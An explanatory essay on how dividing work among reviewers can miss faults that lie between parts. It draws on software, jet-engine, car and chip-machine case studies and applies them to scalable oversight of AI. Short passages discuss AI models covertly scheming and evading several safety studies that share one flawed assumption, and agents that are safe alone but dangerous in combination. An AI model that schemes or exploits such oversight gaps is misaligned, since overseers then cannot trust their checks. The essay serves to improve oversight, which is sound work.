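# When breaking a task into parts loses what the overseer needed to see

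## What a split task can hide from the person judging it

Decomposed oversight means judging a large piece of work by having reviewers check its parts and then combining their reports. Aviation authorities, software companies and AI developers all depend on it, because few of their products are small enough for one person to examine whole. Its main weakness is that some faults lie in how the parts fit together, so the whole can fail even when every part passes review.

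In *The Secret History of Information Hiding*, the software engineer David Parnas (2002) recalls a case from a year he spent at a Philips computer company in the Netherlands, beginning in 1969. Over lunch, Jan, a colleague writing a compiler (a program that translates code into machine instructions), asked the database expert, Johan, what it meant to open a file. Johan drew on a napkin the layout of a control block, the record of addresses and control bits behind the command. The napkin went into a binder, and other members of the compiler team made copies. Months later the layout had to change, but nobody updated the napkin. When the company put the two products together, they did not work properly. It took some time to find out why, and longer to correct the compiler.

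Neither program was wrong on its own. A reviewer who compared the compiler with the napkin would have found that they agreed, and a reviewer of the database would have found that its code matched the new layout.

The compiler and the database were modules. A module is a part with many dependencies inside it and few on other parts. An interface is everything through which one part affects another, whether or not anyone has written it down. Including what is unwritten follows Parnas, whose 1971 paper Colyer (2016) summarises in *Information distribution aspects of design methodology*. Parnas held that the connections between modules are the assumptions that modules make about each other. He thought it a dangerous oversimplification to define them as the calls modules make and the data they share, as many programmers did.

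A Hadoop developer gives an example in the comments on Colyer's page. Hadoop is a system for storing very large files. Several threads of a program could safely write to its output stream at once, although Java's specification does not require this. HBase, a database that runs on Hadoop, came to depend on this behavior, and it broke when Hadoop's developers shipped an encrypting stream that behaved differently. The commenter says the developers learn of such assumptions when users complain.

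Both stories are examples of cross-module failure, a fault in how two or more parts fit together even though each part passes a local check. In a local check, someone examines one part without seeing the rest.

An emergent failure is a harmful property of the whole that nobody can trace to any one part or interface. A proof in *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) helps show how this differs from a cross-module failure. Suppose a forbidden result requires capabilities A and B, and one AI agent has only A while another has only B. Neither can reach the result alone, but they can together. This is a cross-module failure, because the trouble sits in the link between two known agents. Now suppose the result also requires C, which only a third agent has. Every agent and every pair of agents passes, but the three together fail. The paper also shows that a diagram of pairwise links cannot represent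 even the two-agent case. If each arrow runs from one capability to one other, any route to the forbidden result starts from a single capability, and an agent with that capability could already reach the result alone.

### Why oversight of AI splits the work

Scalable oversight is the study of how a weaker overseer can supervise a stronger AI system (*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, 2026) whose work the overseer could not judge unaided. The usual approach is to split the task into parts. In iterated amplification, proposed in 2018, the training signal for a hard question comes from combining answers to easier subquestions. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute observe in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that in most existing protocols, people judge subtasks within their reach and the protocol uses those judgements to assess the main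 task. They think this is useful as long as each subtask is easier to judge correctly than the whole, but how often that holds for AI safety research is, in their view, an open question.

The computation needed to check a whole system also pushes overseers towards splitting it. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) considers agents with limited memory, each of which can be in at most N states, and calls a system unsafe if any agent ever requests a program from a dangerous set. Running a system of n agents for Nⁿ steps settles whether it is safe on a given input. With ten agents of 1,000 states each, that is 10³⁰ steps, which is too many to run. Running the ten agents separately takes at most 10,000 steps, which is easy, but it doesn't show whether the system as a whole is safe.

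### Weak links and hidden details

The classic reason for expecting a split to work comes from the economist Herbert Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). Simon describes two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, who build watches of 1,000 parts and are often interrupted by phone calls. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch, it falls apart. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, joins ten of those into a larger unit, and joins ten larger units into a watch, so he loses only the unit he is working on when the phone rings. If the chance of interruption is 1% each time a part is added, Simon estimates that Tempus takes about 4,000 times as long as Hora to finish a watch.

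That figure is about double what it should be, because it is based on Hora adding only five parts per attempt, when nine attempts in ten reach the full ten. The expected number of additions for an assembly of n parts is (0.99⁻ⁿ − 1)/0.01, which gives about 2.3 million for Tempus and about 1,170 for all 111 of Hora's assemblies. A ratio near 2,000 still supports Simon's point that complex things with stable parts have time to come into existence, so complex things tend to have parts.

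Simon calls the resulting structure near-decomposability. In a nearly decomposable system, interactions are strong within each part and weak between parts. His example is a building with perfect insulation on the outside, good insulation between rooms, and thin partitions that divide each room into cubicles. Heat moves quickly between cubicles in the same room and slowly between rooms, so each room settles to its own temperature within hours, nearly independently of the others, and the rooms converge over several days. Simon generalizes that each part behaves almost as if the others were absent in the short run, and depends only on their aggregate behavior in the long run. Once each room has settled, one thermometer per room is therefore enough to describe how the whole building's temperature will change.

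The thermometer reduces a room to one number, and whether that number is a good report depends on what somebody wants to know. Suppose the four cubicles in one room start at 20, 20, 20 and 60 degrees, and those in another all start at 30. Both rooms average 30 degrees and will affect the rest of the building in much the same way over the following days, so an engineer sizing the heating can treat them as equal. An inspector who must find out whether any cubicle was dangerously hot needs the separate temperatures. Near-decomposability justifies using a summary to predict the system's slow behaviour, but not to answer every question an overseer might ask.

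Simon saw part of this difficulty. He writes that people tend to describe complex objects in outline, which leaves out the relations between a detail of one part and a detail of another. He expects this to do little harm in a nearly decomposable system, where interactions between parts are weak and those relations matter only in aggregate. But "weak" refers to the strength of an interaction in the equations, and a connection that rarely carries anything can still carry the one thing that matters. The control block, for example, was a thin link between two large programs.

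Parnas turned the idea of weakly connected parts into a design principle called information hiding, which became widely known through a 1972 article. It tells designers to give each module its own secrets. *Parnas Modular Structure* says that details likely to change independently belong in separate modules, and that interfaces should contain only assumptions that are unlikely to change. Parnas wanted designers to enforce this by controlling who receives which documents. He argued that good programmers use whatever they know, so they should not have information they should not use. Colyer wondered whether Parnas would still object in 2016 to showing a module's source code to other teams. Parnas replied in the comments that he would, and that those teams should get good documentation of the interface instead.

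An experiment by Parnas suggests that the rule works. He divided a student project into five modules, had up to four students write each one by different methods, and gave them only a shared description of the interfaces. He then tested 25 randomly chosen combinations out of at most 1,024, and all of them eventually ran. Where builders have specified the interfaces that well, a reviewer can check each module against its specification and expect the assembled program to work.

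But an overseer may need details that a builder can safely ignore. Suppose two modules rely on the same outside library, and this dependency isn't visible from outside either module. A programmer working on a third module doesn't need to know about it, but someone judging whether one compromised library could disable both modules does. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes this kind of correlation across shared supply-chain components among the risks that developers of AI agents should model.

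Hiding can also fail without anybody noticing. Parnas admits that the small indexing program he used to explain his principle broke it. Every module relied on the data being strings of strings, so nobody could introduce a much faster sorting method by changing only one module. He writes that in thirty years, people had noticed the flaw only once. Readers probably missed it because the modules were fully consistent with one another.

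### A test for what the reports preserve

The difference between what builders and overseers need can be put exactly. Suppose a whole has n parts, and part i is in state xᵢ. The state includes everything about the part that its reviewer could see, such as its weight, its code or the units it uses. The reviewer sends the judge a report, rᵢ(xᵢ), which could be one word or the complete design. The whole deserves a verdict V(x₁, …, xₙ). The split preserves what the judge needs only if any two wholes with the same reports deserve the same verdict:

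if rᵢ(xᵢ) = rᵢ(yᵢ) for every i, then V(x₁, …, xₙ) = V(y₁, …, yₙ).

When the condition holds, some rule gives the right verdict from the reports alone. When it fails, two wholes that deserve different verdicts can produce identical reports, and even a careful, intelligent judge can't tell them apart. Computer scientists have studied this arrangement since 1979, when, according to *Equality, Revisited* (2015), Yao described players who each see one part of an input and send a single message to a referee. Much of the later work is about how long the messages must be.

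The easiest verdict to preserve is "every part is sound", because the reviewers' pass or fail reports fully determine it. A product with 1,000 parts needs 1,000 one-word reports, however complicated the parts are. Each report is also informative on its own. Suppose a product has two parts, each independently sound with probability one half, so that both are sound a quarter of the time. The judge's uncertainty about the verdict is then 0.811 bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. If the first report is a fail, the uncertainty drops to zero, and if it is a pass, the uncertainty rises to one bit because the verdict now depends on the other part. The average is half a bit, so one report supplies 0.311 bits on average. *Functional Information Decomposition* (2025) gives the same figure for each input of the logical AND.

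The second verdict is "total weight is under 100 kg", and a pass or fail on each part is no longer enough to reach it. Suppose there are three parts, and each reviewer passes anything under 50 kg. Parts of 30, 30 and 35 kg make an acceptable total of 95 kg, while parts of 30, 30 and 45 kg make an unacceptable 105 kg, but the judge receives three passes both times. Each reviewer has to report the part's weight precisely enough to tell such cases apart. If reviewers round to the nearest 5 kg, they report 35, 35 and 35 for both three parts of 33 kg and three parts of 34 kg, although the first total is 99 kg and the second is 102 kg.

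A designer can return to one-word reports by limiting each part to 33 kg. If all three parts stay within the limit, the total cannot exceed 99 kg. But the judge will now reject an acceptable whole whose parts weigh 20, 20 and 40 kg, because the limit replaces the original question with a stricter one that each reviewer can answer by checking only their own part.

Weight is still an easy case because it adds up. Wimsatt (1997), in *Aggregativity*, treats a property of a system as emergent to the extent that it is not a mere sum over the parts and depends on how they are organised. He also notes that the answer can change with how the system is divided, so it can be used to choose between divisions. By his standard, an assembly's excess weight is not emergent. Even if no single part is to blame, the judge only has to add up the parts' weights to find it.

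The third verdict is "both parts use the same unit", the condition that failed on a Mars probe in 1999. Suppose two teams each toss a coin to choose metric or imperial units. A pass from each reviewer means that the part's own arithmetic is right, but not that the units match. To judge that, the judge needs to know which units each part uses. A single part reveals less about this verdict than about the other two. The judge gives even odds that the units match before looking at anything, and still gives even odds after learning that the first part is metric. Either part alone carries zero bits about the verdict, while the two together carry the full one bit needed to settle it. *Quantifying synergistic mutual information* (2012) works out the same numbers for the opposite question, whether two inputs differ, and treats it as the standard example of information that exists only in the combination.

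Inspecting the first part more thoroughly would not help at all, then, as long as the inspector learns nothing about the second. This result depends on the coin tosses. If nine teams in ten use metric, independently of one another, a reviewer who finds imperial units has good reason for alarm, because the chance of a match has dropped to one in ten. Inspecting one part then provides 0.21 of the 0.68 bits of information in the verdict. Checking one part can therefore help a reviewer judge whether the parts fit together, but only where teams tend to follow a shared convention.

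*Pandora's Toolbox* gives a similar example with agents. It constructs two numbered families of agents. Every agent is safe on every input when it runs alone, but joining agent i from the first family to agent j from the second makes an unsafe system exactly when i equals j. Unlike in the units example, the danger comes from a match, but the judge is in the same position. A reviewer could test agent 7 of either family indefinitely and truthfully report that it never did anything wrong. The judge needs to know the agent's number, which a safety review has no obvious reason to mention.

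### Where the loss happens

Information about the whole can go missing in three places: at the split, in the report, or at the recombination.

A loss at the split means that no reviewer sees the relevant fact. If a cable connects two parts and nobody's assignment includes the cable, the verdict depends on something outside x₁, …, xₙ. Even if the reviewers forwarded everything they knew, the judge would still have to guess. The same happens in practice with behaviour that appears only when the parts run together. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that failures between agents often need time to develop and spread, and that question-and-answer tests generally cannot identify them. It recommends assembling all the agents in a sandbox, in the configuration that the operator will deploy, and letting them interact over many rounds. Someone watching can then see the missing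 fact, provided that the sandbox resembles the real setting and that person would recognise the failure.

A loss at the report occurs when a reviewer sees a fact but does not pass it on, as when two reviewers each know the units used in their part but write only "pass". The length of a report is a poor guide to this risk. One word can be enough to report that a part is sound, but a ten-page report that omits the units won't show whether the parts match. Still, heavy compression makes it more likely that a needed fact will be left out. According to *Anthropic Context Engineering*, a summary of guidance from the AI company Anthropic, a subagent may work through tens of thousands of tokens (the word fragments that language models process) and return 1,000 to 2,000 to the agent in charge. The subagent is badly placed to choose what to include, because the importance of a detail in its part can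 depend on a detail in another part that it has never seen.

Finally, the judge may receive the necessary facts but fail to combine them. One report gives metric units on page 12, another gives imperial units on page 40, and the judge passes both. This case meets the preservation test because a correct rule for combining the reports exists, but the judge used a different one. Bowkis and colleagues worry about a subtler version. They imagine ten research papers, each with evidence that a new AI model is not scheming (their term for covertly pursuing a hidden objective). Suppose each study would miss a scheming model half the time. If the misses are independent, the probability that all ten studies miss it is about one in a thousand. But if all ten rest on one assumption that has a one-in-ten chance of being false, and every study would miss a scheming model if that assumption were false, the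 probability is at least one in ten, even if each paper is correct about its own results and uncertainty.

Whether that case is a problem with the report or with the recombination depends on whether the papers state the assumption. Even if they do, a judge who compares the reports in pairs without error could miss the connection because, as Bowkis and colleagues note, a group of papers can be dependent on one another although no two of them are.

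## A jet engine: design interfaces and the teams that discussed them

Examples like these show that reviewers can miss a fault between parts, but not how often the links between parts go unexamined in an ordinary project. In *The Misalignment of Product Architecture and Organizational Structure in Complex Product Development*, Sosa, Eppinger and Rowles (2004) counted such links for the PW4098, a large airliner engine that Pratt & Whitney derived from an earlier model. Craig Rowles worked at the company. They asked experts which of the engine's components affected one another, asked the design teams whom they had consulted, and compared the answers.

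Pratt & Whitney had divided the engine into eight systems, including the fan, the combustion chamber and the low-pressure turbine, and divided these into 54 components. Each component had its own design team, and the teams were grouped by system. Six more teams were integrators, responsible for the whole engine rather than any one part. One of them dealt with rotordynamics, the behaviour of everything in the engine that spins.

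### Laying one matrix over another

The researchers recorded the dependencies in a design structure matrix, a square table that Donald Steward introduced in 1981. Every component has one row and one column, and a mark means that the component in that row depends on the component in that column. For an invented engine section with four components, the matrix could look like this:

| Depends on: | Vanes | Blades | Case | Sensor |
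|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Vanes** | – | | X | |
| **Blades** | X | – | X | |
| **Case** | | X | – | |
| **Sensor** | | | X | – |

The fixed vanes and the sensor are attached to the case. The case must leave clearance for the spinning blades and be strong enough to contain a blade that breaks off. The vanes can also make the blades vibrate, as could happen in the PW4098's low-pressure turbine. The table isn't symmetrical because the blades have no effect on the vanes here.

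A second matrix of the same shape has a mark wherever the row's team asked the column's team for technical information during detailed design. The researchers lay this matrix over the first. Suppose the blade team consulted the case team but never the vane team. The cell for blades and case then has both marks, and the cell for blades and vanes has only the mark for an interface. If the sensor team asked the blade team how hot the blades get, although nobody had listed a dependency between the two, their cell has only the mark for a conversation.

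For the real engine, the experts considered five kinds of dependency: spatial, structural, material, energy and information. They scored each from −2 (the effect would harm the component) to +2 (the component needs it to work). The researchers added up the scores, ignoring minus signs, and called an interface strong if the total exceeded 4. For the second matrix, they surveyed key members of the teams about how often the teams had talked at the busiest time and how critical the exchange was. Members of 57 of the 60 teams replied. For the other three, the researchers assumed that contact had been mutual.

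With 54 components there are 2,862 cells to compare, since each component could depend on any of the other 53.

| | Known interface | No known interface | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Teams talked** | 349 | 74 | 423 |
| **Teams did not talk** | 220 | 2,219 | 2,439 |
| **Total** | 569 | 2,293 | 2,862 |

The experts knew of 569 interfaces. For 220 of them (39%), the team that depended on the other component reported no direct interaction with the team designing it. Of the 423 interactions that teams did report, 74 (17%) were between teams whose components had no known interface.

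Sosa and colleagues point out that 90% of the cells came out as expected, but most of those cells belong to pairs of teams that had no known reason to talk and did not. For an overseer who wants to know whether teams discussed the interfaces they shared, the more relevant figure is the 39% of known interfaces where they did not interact. The teams were still far from talking at random, since they interacted at 61% of the known interfaces and in only 3% of the cells without one.

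### Where teams did not talk

In an online supplement, Sosa and colleagues report that teams interacted at 81% of the 231 interfaces within a system, but at only 48% of the 338 interfaces between systems. Therefore, about 176 of the 220 interfaces where teams did not interact were between systems.

After the researchers allowed for the fact that both interfaces and conversations cluster inside groups, an interface between two teams predicted conversation better across group boundaries than within them. This suggests that engineers did not pay less attention to an interface because it led outside their group. The raw counts help to explain the result. Two teams in the same group talked in about 22% of cases without a known interface and in 81% of cases with one. For teams in different groups, the figures were about 2% and 48%. Engineers did talk across boundaries when they knew of a reason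 to, but they had little of the routine contact that teams within a group had anyway.

Some of these gaps were at important interfaces. Over the whole engine, teams favoured strong interfaces, interacting at 72% of them and 53% of weak ones. Between groups, the figures were 54% and 45%, a difference the researchers could not distinguish from chance. Strength may still have mattered there, but teams left about 53 strong interfaces between groups without direct discussion. In follow-up interviews, engineers confirmed that they had mistaken many strong interfaces between groups for weak ones, and so had no plans for dealing with them. A reviewer who passes on only the outside connections that seem important could make the same mistake.

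Some teams may have learned what they needed from a third team that was in touch with both sides. Among pairs of teams that did not talk directly, 5% of those with no possible go-between had an unmatched interface, compared with 10% with one and 20% with more than one. After further statistical controls, this pattern held only inside groups. That fits the engineers' accounts that many components on this engine were supposed to keep their positions while the loads or temperatures between them changed, and that teams heard about unplanned changes from neighbours in their own group. But only about 44 of the 220 unmatched interfaces lay inside a group, so these go-betweens can explain at most about a fifth of them.

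The type of system also seemed to affect whether teams discussed an interface. Sosa and colleagues called six of the systems modular because they interfaced mainly with a few physical neighbours. The other two, "mechanical components" and "externals and controls", were integrative, with interfaces to most of the engine. Teams interacted at 36% of the 110 interfaces between two modular systems, compared with 54% of the 228 between an integrative system and another system. Some teams said they handled integrative interfaces better because these tended to affect several aspects of their design. The result is tentative, since it lost statistical significance (p = 0.131) when the researchers allowed for indirect links through a third component. If it holds, it complicates Simon's and Parnas's case for weakly connected parts. A clean division makes each part easier to work on alone, but it may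 leave teams less practised at handling the connections that remain.

Pratt & Whitney required teams to update a Component Requirements Document regularly, partly to make them talk to other groups. In one case, a team in the low-pressure turbine group realized that a test of the fan would send high loads through the engine, so it needed to meet a fan team. In two other cases, teams kept to the written requirements and saw no need to meet. Loads passed between their components in ways the document did not mention, and nobody checked those loads, which led to problems later. A reviewer who compared each component with its written requirements could have approved every component.

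### What the missed interfaces cost

When teams missed a weak interface, the engine usually lost a very small amount of performance or durability. Even a small loss can become expensive, because an engine is expected to last 25 to 30 years and the manufacturer may face warranty or service costs throughout.

The teams missed two strong interfaces, both between modular systems, and these caused major setbacks in a programme that otherwise set new industry standards for speed and cost. One led to excessive loads in early tests that badly damaged the hardware, so the company had to redesign components and rebuild test engines. The other led to excessive loads that shortened the life of a critical component. Nobody discovered this problem until the first engines had entered service, and it cost substantially more to fix because it affected engines in production as well as those in testing.

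Conversations between teams with no known interface were often useful. *Organizational Structure, Subsystem Interaction Pattern, and Misalignments in Complex NPD Projects*, a later simulation study, uses the term "spurious communications" for contact between teams whose subsystems are not linked. On the PW4098, 25 of the 74 such interactions were between modular systems, and many of those concerned interfaces the experts had not identified. Some teams were using their experience of earlier engines to look for problems before the tests. The list of 569 interfaces was therefore incomplete, and the 39% covers only gaps that someone could have found by checking it.

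For the next engine, Pratt & Whitney assigned some of these interfaces, and the two behind the setbacks, to new or existing teams. One new team took charge of the loads that spread through the engine when a fan blade breaks off.

### What the integration teams may have covered

These figures exclude the six integration teams. Sosa and colleagues left them out because they dealt with almost every component team, so their contacts would reveal no particular pattern. That is reasonable for a study of how component teams pair up, but it omits the people whose job was to integrate the components. The survey recorded 257 interactions that involved an integration team, which is 38% of those possible, compared with 15% between component teams.

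Some of those interactions may have dealt with some of the 220 interfaces. In the supplement, the researchers report no significant evidence that component teams exchanged information through the integrators. But a survey of who talked to whom can't settle the matter. If the rotordynamics team spoke to both the blade team and the vane team, it may have resolved the vibration between them or discussed something else. How many unmatched interfaces the integrators covered is unknown, but they evidently did not cover all of them, since the two costly ones were missed even though six teams were responsible for the whole engine.

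An interface that nobody discussed is not necessarily a fault, because a team could rely on what it already knew if the interface had not changed since the previous engine. Conversely, a matched interface may not have been discussed, because a match shows only that one team got some technical information from the other, which may have been about something else. An overseer could use the 220 cells as a list of places to look, but treating them all as defects would overstate the danger.

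### Coordination and warranty claims in cars

The engine study gives two expensive examples of missed interfaces, but it does not test whether parts with more missed interfaces generally turn out worse. *The Impact of Misalignment of Organizational Structure and Product Architecture on Quality* (Gokpinar, Hopp and Iravani, 2010) tests this using warranty repairs on a major car company's vehicles.

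The researchers could not easily survey the engineers. Wallace Hopp told the trade publication Reliable Plant that the team needed cars that had been on sale for at least a year, so the design work had begun as much as five years earlier and many of the engineers had moved on. The company refused to release email and phone records, so the researchers used engineering change orders, the forms that document nearly every step in designing a vehicle's parts. *In-house Globalization* (Gokpinar, Hopp and Iravani, 2011) describes how they also mapped the product from these orders. The company divides a vehicle into 243 subsystems, and the researchers strengthened the link between two subsystems each time parts from both appeared in the same order for a new release. The orders also showed which engineers worked on each subsystem and how often they dealt with one another. A subsystem has a coordination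 deficit when its links in the product exceed the links between the engineers.

Subsystems with larger deficits had more warranty claims in the 2005 model year, and the result held when the researchers repeated the analysis for 2006. The second analysis used 3,159 observations and allowed for earlier claims, the share of new parts and several other factors. It estimated 2.44 more warranty incidents for each additional unit of deficit, but no subsystem had a deficit above 0.29. An increase of one standard deviation, or 0.068, corresponds to about 0.17 more incidents, which is less than 4% of the average of 4.5.

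Some of that may have another cause, because subsystems with many links to the rest of the car also tended to have larger deficits (the correlation was 0.52). The model that includes the deficit leaves out this measure of centrality. Hopp told Reliable Plant that inadequate communication caused roughly 20% of design problems. Managers in the industry had told the researchers that design accounts for about 40% of quality problems, so inadequate communication would account for about 8% of them.

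Claims rose with a subsystem's centrality up to a point and then fell. Hopp's explanation is that everybody expects complex systems to be difficult and gives them plenty of attention, while simple systems need little coordination and the ones in between get overlooked. The engineers at Pratt & Whitney said something similar about the strong interfaces they had mistaken for weak ones.

In the 2011 paper, the effect of dividing work depended on how connected the work was. Across 28,540 change orders, each additional design site raised the odds of a late finish by 38%. Engineers made more design errors when the company spread a highly central subsystem over more sites, but slightly fewer when it spread a subsystem with few links. Gokpinar and colleagues suggest that spreading work let the company use the sites with the best specialists, and that this benefit outweighed the burden of coordination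 where there was little to coordinate. The company chose which work to spread, so the comparison is not an experiment.

### Conway's law

Pratt & Whitney organized its teams to match its engine. Melvin Conway (1968), in *How do committees invent?*, argued that organizations also shape what they design, producing systems that copy their own communication structure. The Jargon File's *Conway's Law* gives the popular version, in which four groups writing a compiler will produce a four-pass compiler. Conway recalls that the *Harvard Business Review* rejected the article for not proving its thesis. The computing magazine *Datamation* published it in April 1968, and Fred Brooks later gave Conway's law its name in *The Mythical Man-Month*.

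Conway also argued that however a design team is organized, it cannot effectively pursue some designs, because the people who would need to talk have no channel for it. Whoever organizes the team has therefore already made some design decisions, knowingly or not. By the same reasoning, if managers assign one reviewer to each team's component, the reviewers may see the interfaces between components no better than the teams did.

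The mirroring hypothesis is that an organization's structure will match the structure of its product. Colfer and Baldwin (2016) reviewed 142 empirical studies in *The mirroring hypothesis* and found that mirroring was common within firms and across industries, but not universal. They explain it as a way to save scarce mental effort. Wikipedia's *Conway's law* lists further supporting case studies, including one that Nagappan, Murphy and Basili carried out with Microsoft. Colfer and Baldwin had concluded from the exceptions, in a 2010 version of their review, that designers can coordinate without mirroring if they have "actionable transparency", roughly the ability to see the evolving design and act on what they see.

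Whether an organization mirrors its product can depend on what the researcher measures. On the organization chart, the PW4098's teams matched the engine exactly, with one team for each component and one group for each system. But in the survey, the same teams had discussed 61% of the known interfaces. A match also doesn't show whether the interfaces or the conversations came first. Sosa and colleagues think interfaces mostly drive conversations, but they accept that conversations may have shaped some of the interfaces.

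The Product Development and Management Association's *Toward a Contingent Model of Mirroring Between Product and Organization* presents mirroring as a choice that depends on circumstances. It advises managers that to get the organizational benefits of a modular product, a firm needs both standard interfaces and access to people who know how the components interact. Even for a modular product, it recommends a more integrated organization when the industry is seeing significant innovation or when customers demand high performance or reliability, as an engine maker's customers do.

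A firm can also use a dependency matrix to find out what a new design will require of its teams. Sinha, James and de Weck did this for a large engineered system with a new architecture in *Interplay between product architecture and organizational structure* (2012). They estimated that it would need 55 new interactions between teams, an increase of 25%, and 38 new ones within teams. Engineers may not notice these new links unaided, because established firms build their knowledge of the old design into their habits of communication, as Rebecca Henderson and Kim Clark argued in 1990. Someone planning a review of AI-written work could make a similar count before assigning reviewers.

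## Chip-making machines and outsourced cars: when the division of work outlasts the design

The PW4098 was a new version of an existing engine, so its designers could rely on much of what they knew about how the parts affected one another. Such knowledge can mislead engineers when a new product has familiar parts but different links between them. Henderson and Clark (1990), in *Architectural Innovation*, studied this problem among makers of photolithographic aligners, the machines that print circuit patterns on silicon wafers. A newcomer took the lead in each of the industry's four changes of design, although the core technologies barely changed.

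An aligner shines light through a mask, a kind of stencil, onto a wafer coated with a light-sensitive chemical. A chip maker may repeat this up to twenty times for one device, and every layer must line up with the one before. The first machines pressed the mask against the wafer, which could damage the mask or contaminate the wafer. Proximity aligners left a small gap between the two. Scanners used mirrors to project the image of the mask onto the wafer, and steppers projected it through a lens onto one area of the wafer after another.

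| Type of aligner | Leading firm | Its share of sales, 1962–1986 | Share of the previous type's leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact | Cobilt | 44% | – |
| Proximity | Canon | 67% | none listed (Cobilt) |
| Scanner | Perkin-Elmer | 78% | 21% (Canon) |
| First-generation stepper | GCA | 55% | 10% (Perkin-Elmer) |
| Second-generation stepper | Nikon | 70% | 12% (GCA) |

The last row is the least certain, because second-generation steppers were still new in 1986. In nearly every case, the established firm invested heavily in the next type of machine but had little success with it.

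### Familiar parts with new links

Henderson and Clark call this kind of change architectural innovation. It alters how a product's components are linked but leaves each component's core design concept, and the science behind it, largely unchanged. Their example is a company that makes large ceiling fans. A better blade would be an incremental innovation. Central air conditioning would be a radical one, because it needs compressors and refrigerants that the company knows nothing about. A portable fan would be an architectural innovation. It still has a blade, a motor and controls, but the motor now sits in the room beside the blade, and the weight of the housing may affect how the blade performs.

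A company can overlook an architectural innovation because it looks like something the company already knows how to make, whereas a radical innovation is hard to miss because the company plainly lacks the skills for it. Xerox had invented the core technologies of the plain-paper copier, but when rivals introduced smaller copiers in the mid-1970s, it took almost eight years to produce a competitive one and lost half its market share in that time.

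Henderson and Clark attribute this to how firms store what they know. Once an industry has settled on a standard design, engineers stop comparing different arrangements and work on improving the parts. The fan company has its motor group and blade group meet every week because the motor and the blade affect each other, and this meeting serves as a communication channel. Engineers also learn what to ignore. Those who design the controls need to know the motor's torque and power but almost nothing about its materials, so they stop paying attention to materials, a habit that serves as an information filter. Channels and filters save time, and eventually people use them without thinking.

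When the design changes, the motor and blade groups keep meeting, but they may be discussing the wrong things and may find out only when the product fails.

Car engineers ran into this problem in the 1970s with a new high-strength steel that allowed thinner, lighter panels. One carmaker's body group used its traditional method to design a hood in the new steel, and in tests the hood shook with the engine's vibrations. The method had always worked with ordinary steel, but nobody could fully explain why, so nobody could predict that the new steel would behave differently.

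### Kasper's verdict on Canon's machine

Kasper Instruments, founded in 1968, supplied about half the market for contact aligners by 1973. Its skilled designers had reduced the smallest feature its machines could print from fifteen microns to five. In 1973 Kasper also became the first company to sell a contact aligner that could work in proximity mode, several years before Canon's proximity aligner came into general use. Nearly half the aligners it sold from 1974 onwards could do this, but customers rarely used the mode. Kasper ended up with 8% of proximity sales. Its sales declined steadily, and it left the industry in 1981.

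Both types of machine have a mechanism that sets the gap between the mask and the wafer. In a contact aligner, it only keeps them apart while the operator lines them up. They touch during the exposure, which makes it easy to keep them parallel, so small errors in the mechanism have little effect on the image. In a proximity aligner, the mechanism has to place the mask at exactly the right height and hold it parallel to the wafer. Its accuracy depends as much on how it interacts with the other components as on its own design. Kasper's engineers thought of the proximity aligner as a modified contact aligner and changed the mechanism only slightly.

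Customers soon complained about accuracy. The cause could have been the mechanism or wafers distorted during processing. Processing had been the main source of trouble with contact aligners, so Kasper's staff blamed it for many of the new problems and spent very little time on the mechanism. When Canon's aligner appeared, a team at Kasper evaluated it and called it a mere copy of their own. The team used Kasper's criteria for its own machines, which came from its experience with contact aligners, and overlooked Canon's redesigned gap mechanism because they did not consider it important.

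Kasper's team had enough access, since it was evaluating a complete machine. But its criteria led to the same report for two machines that deserved different verdicts. A split fails the preservation test when this happens. Applying the criteria more carefully would not have helped.

The case is not a pure example of architectural innovation because, as Henderson and Clark acknowledge, Kasper also failed to learn how to build a more accurate and stable gap mechanism, which is component knowledge. Kasper also had trouble with automatic alignment and high-volume manufacturing, and changed top management several times in the late 1970s. Henderson and Clark judge that outdated knowledge of the links between components was critical to its decline, but their evidence cannot show how much of the decline it caused. They interviewed more than a hundred people in 1987 and 1988, when everyone knew which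 firms had won, and they chose the industry partly because it offered several examples of the effect. They did circulate each firm's history among people who knew the firm well and discuss its accuracy with them.

Perkin-Elmer's engineers made a different mistake when they compared scanners with steppers. They accurately forecast the progress of individual components in both systems, so anyone who checked the forecasts one by one would have approved them. But the engineers failed to see how improvements in lenses and in the light-sensitive coatings would combine to give steppers a decisive advantage.

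GCA's staff, like Kasper's, first called their rival's machine a copy. Even after they recognized the threat from Nikon, they struggled to understand why its stepper worked better. Nikon had changed how the optical system fitted with the rest of the machine. GCA had organized its engineers by component, so few of them were responsible for understanding that kind of change.

### Why a carmaker could not buy performance in pieces

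Kasper's engineers misjudged a component they designed themselves, but a carmaker that leaves most components to suppliers may have few engineers who understand them at all. Zirpoli and Becker's *The limits of design and engineering outsourcing* (2011) examines a major European carmaker that took outsourcing to an extreme. A companion paper, Becker and Zirpoli's *Beyond product architecture* (2011), identifies the carmaker as Fiat and draws on 77 interviews at Fiat, its research centres and its suppliers.

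During the 1990s Fiat handed the design of whole systems to suppliers, including the brakes, the dashboard, the air conditioning, and the seat belts and airbags. At the peak, suppliers did 85% of the engineering design, measured by the value of the vehicle. That figure includes work by suppliers Fiat owned, as Zirpoli and Becker (2017) note in *How to avoid innovation competence loss in R&D outsourcing*. Fiat's managers wanted to specialize in putting systems together and leave the systems themselves to others, as much of the management literature advised at the time.

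MIT Sloan Management Review's *What Happens When You Outsource Too Much?* describes a carmaker it calls Alpha, whose history closely resembles Fiat's. The article distinguishes between integrating physical systems and integrating their performance. Standard interfaces can take care of physical integration, so a supplier's dashboard will fit into the car if the bolts and plugs match. But buyers also want a car that protects them in a crash and does not vibrate at high speed, and no single supplier provides either. Crash protection depends on the chassis, bonnet size, engine, seats, airbags and belts together.

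In principle, a carmaker can turn such a goal into a target for each part, much as a designer can divide a weight limit among three parts. Weights simply add up, but to set a vibration target for each part, an engineer has to know which frequencies the engine produces, how the body transmits them and which panels will resonate. The body group that designed the thin steel hood might well have met a requirement to avoid certain frequencies, but someone would first have had to understand the new hood well enough to write that requirement.

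Electronics made the problem worse. Engineers had usually designed the fuel and air intake, the engine and the exhaust system one after another, and a supplier could develop the catalytic converter separately. Then carmakers added oxygen sensors and software that used their readings to adjust the fuel supply, so the engine and the exhaust system now depended on each other whenever the car was running. Fiat was outsourcing more of the design work just as the car was becoming harder to divide into parts that could be designed separately.

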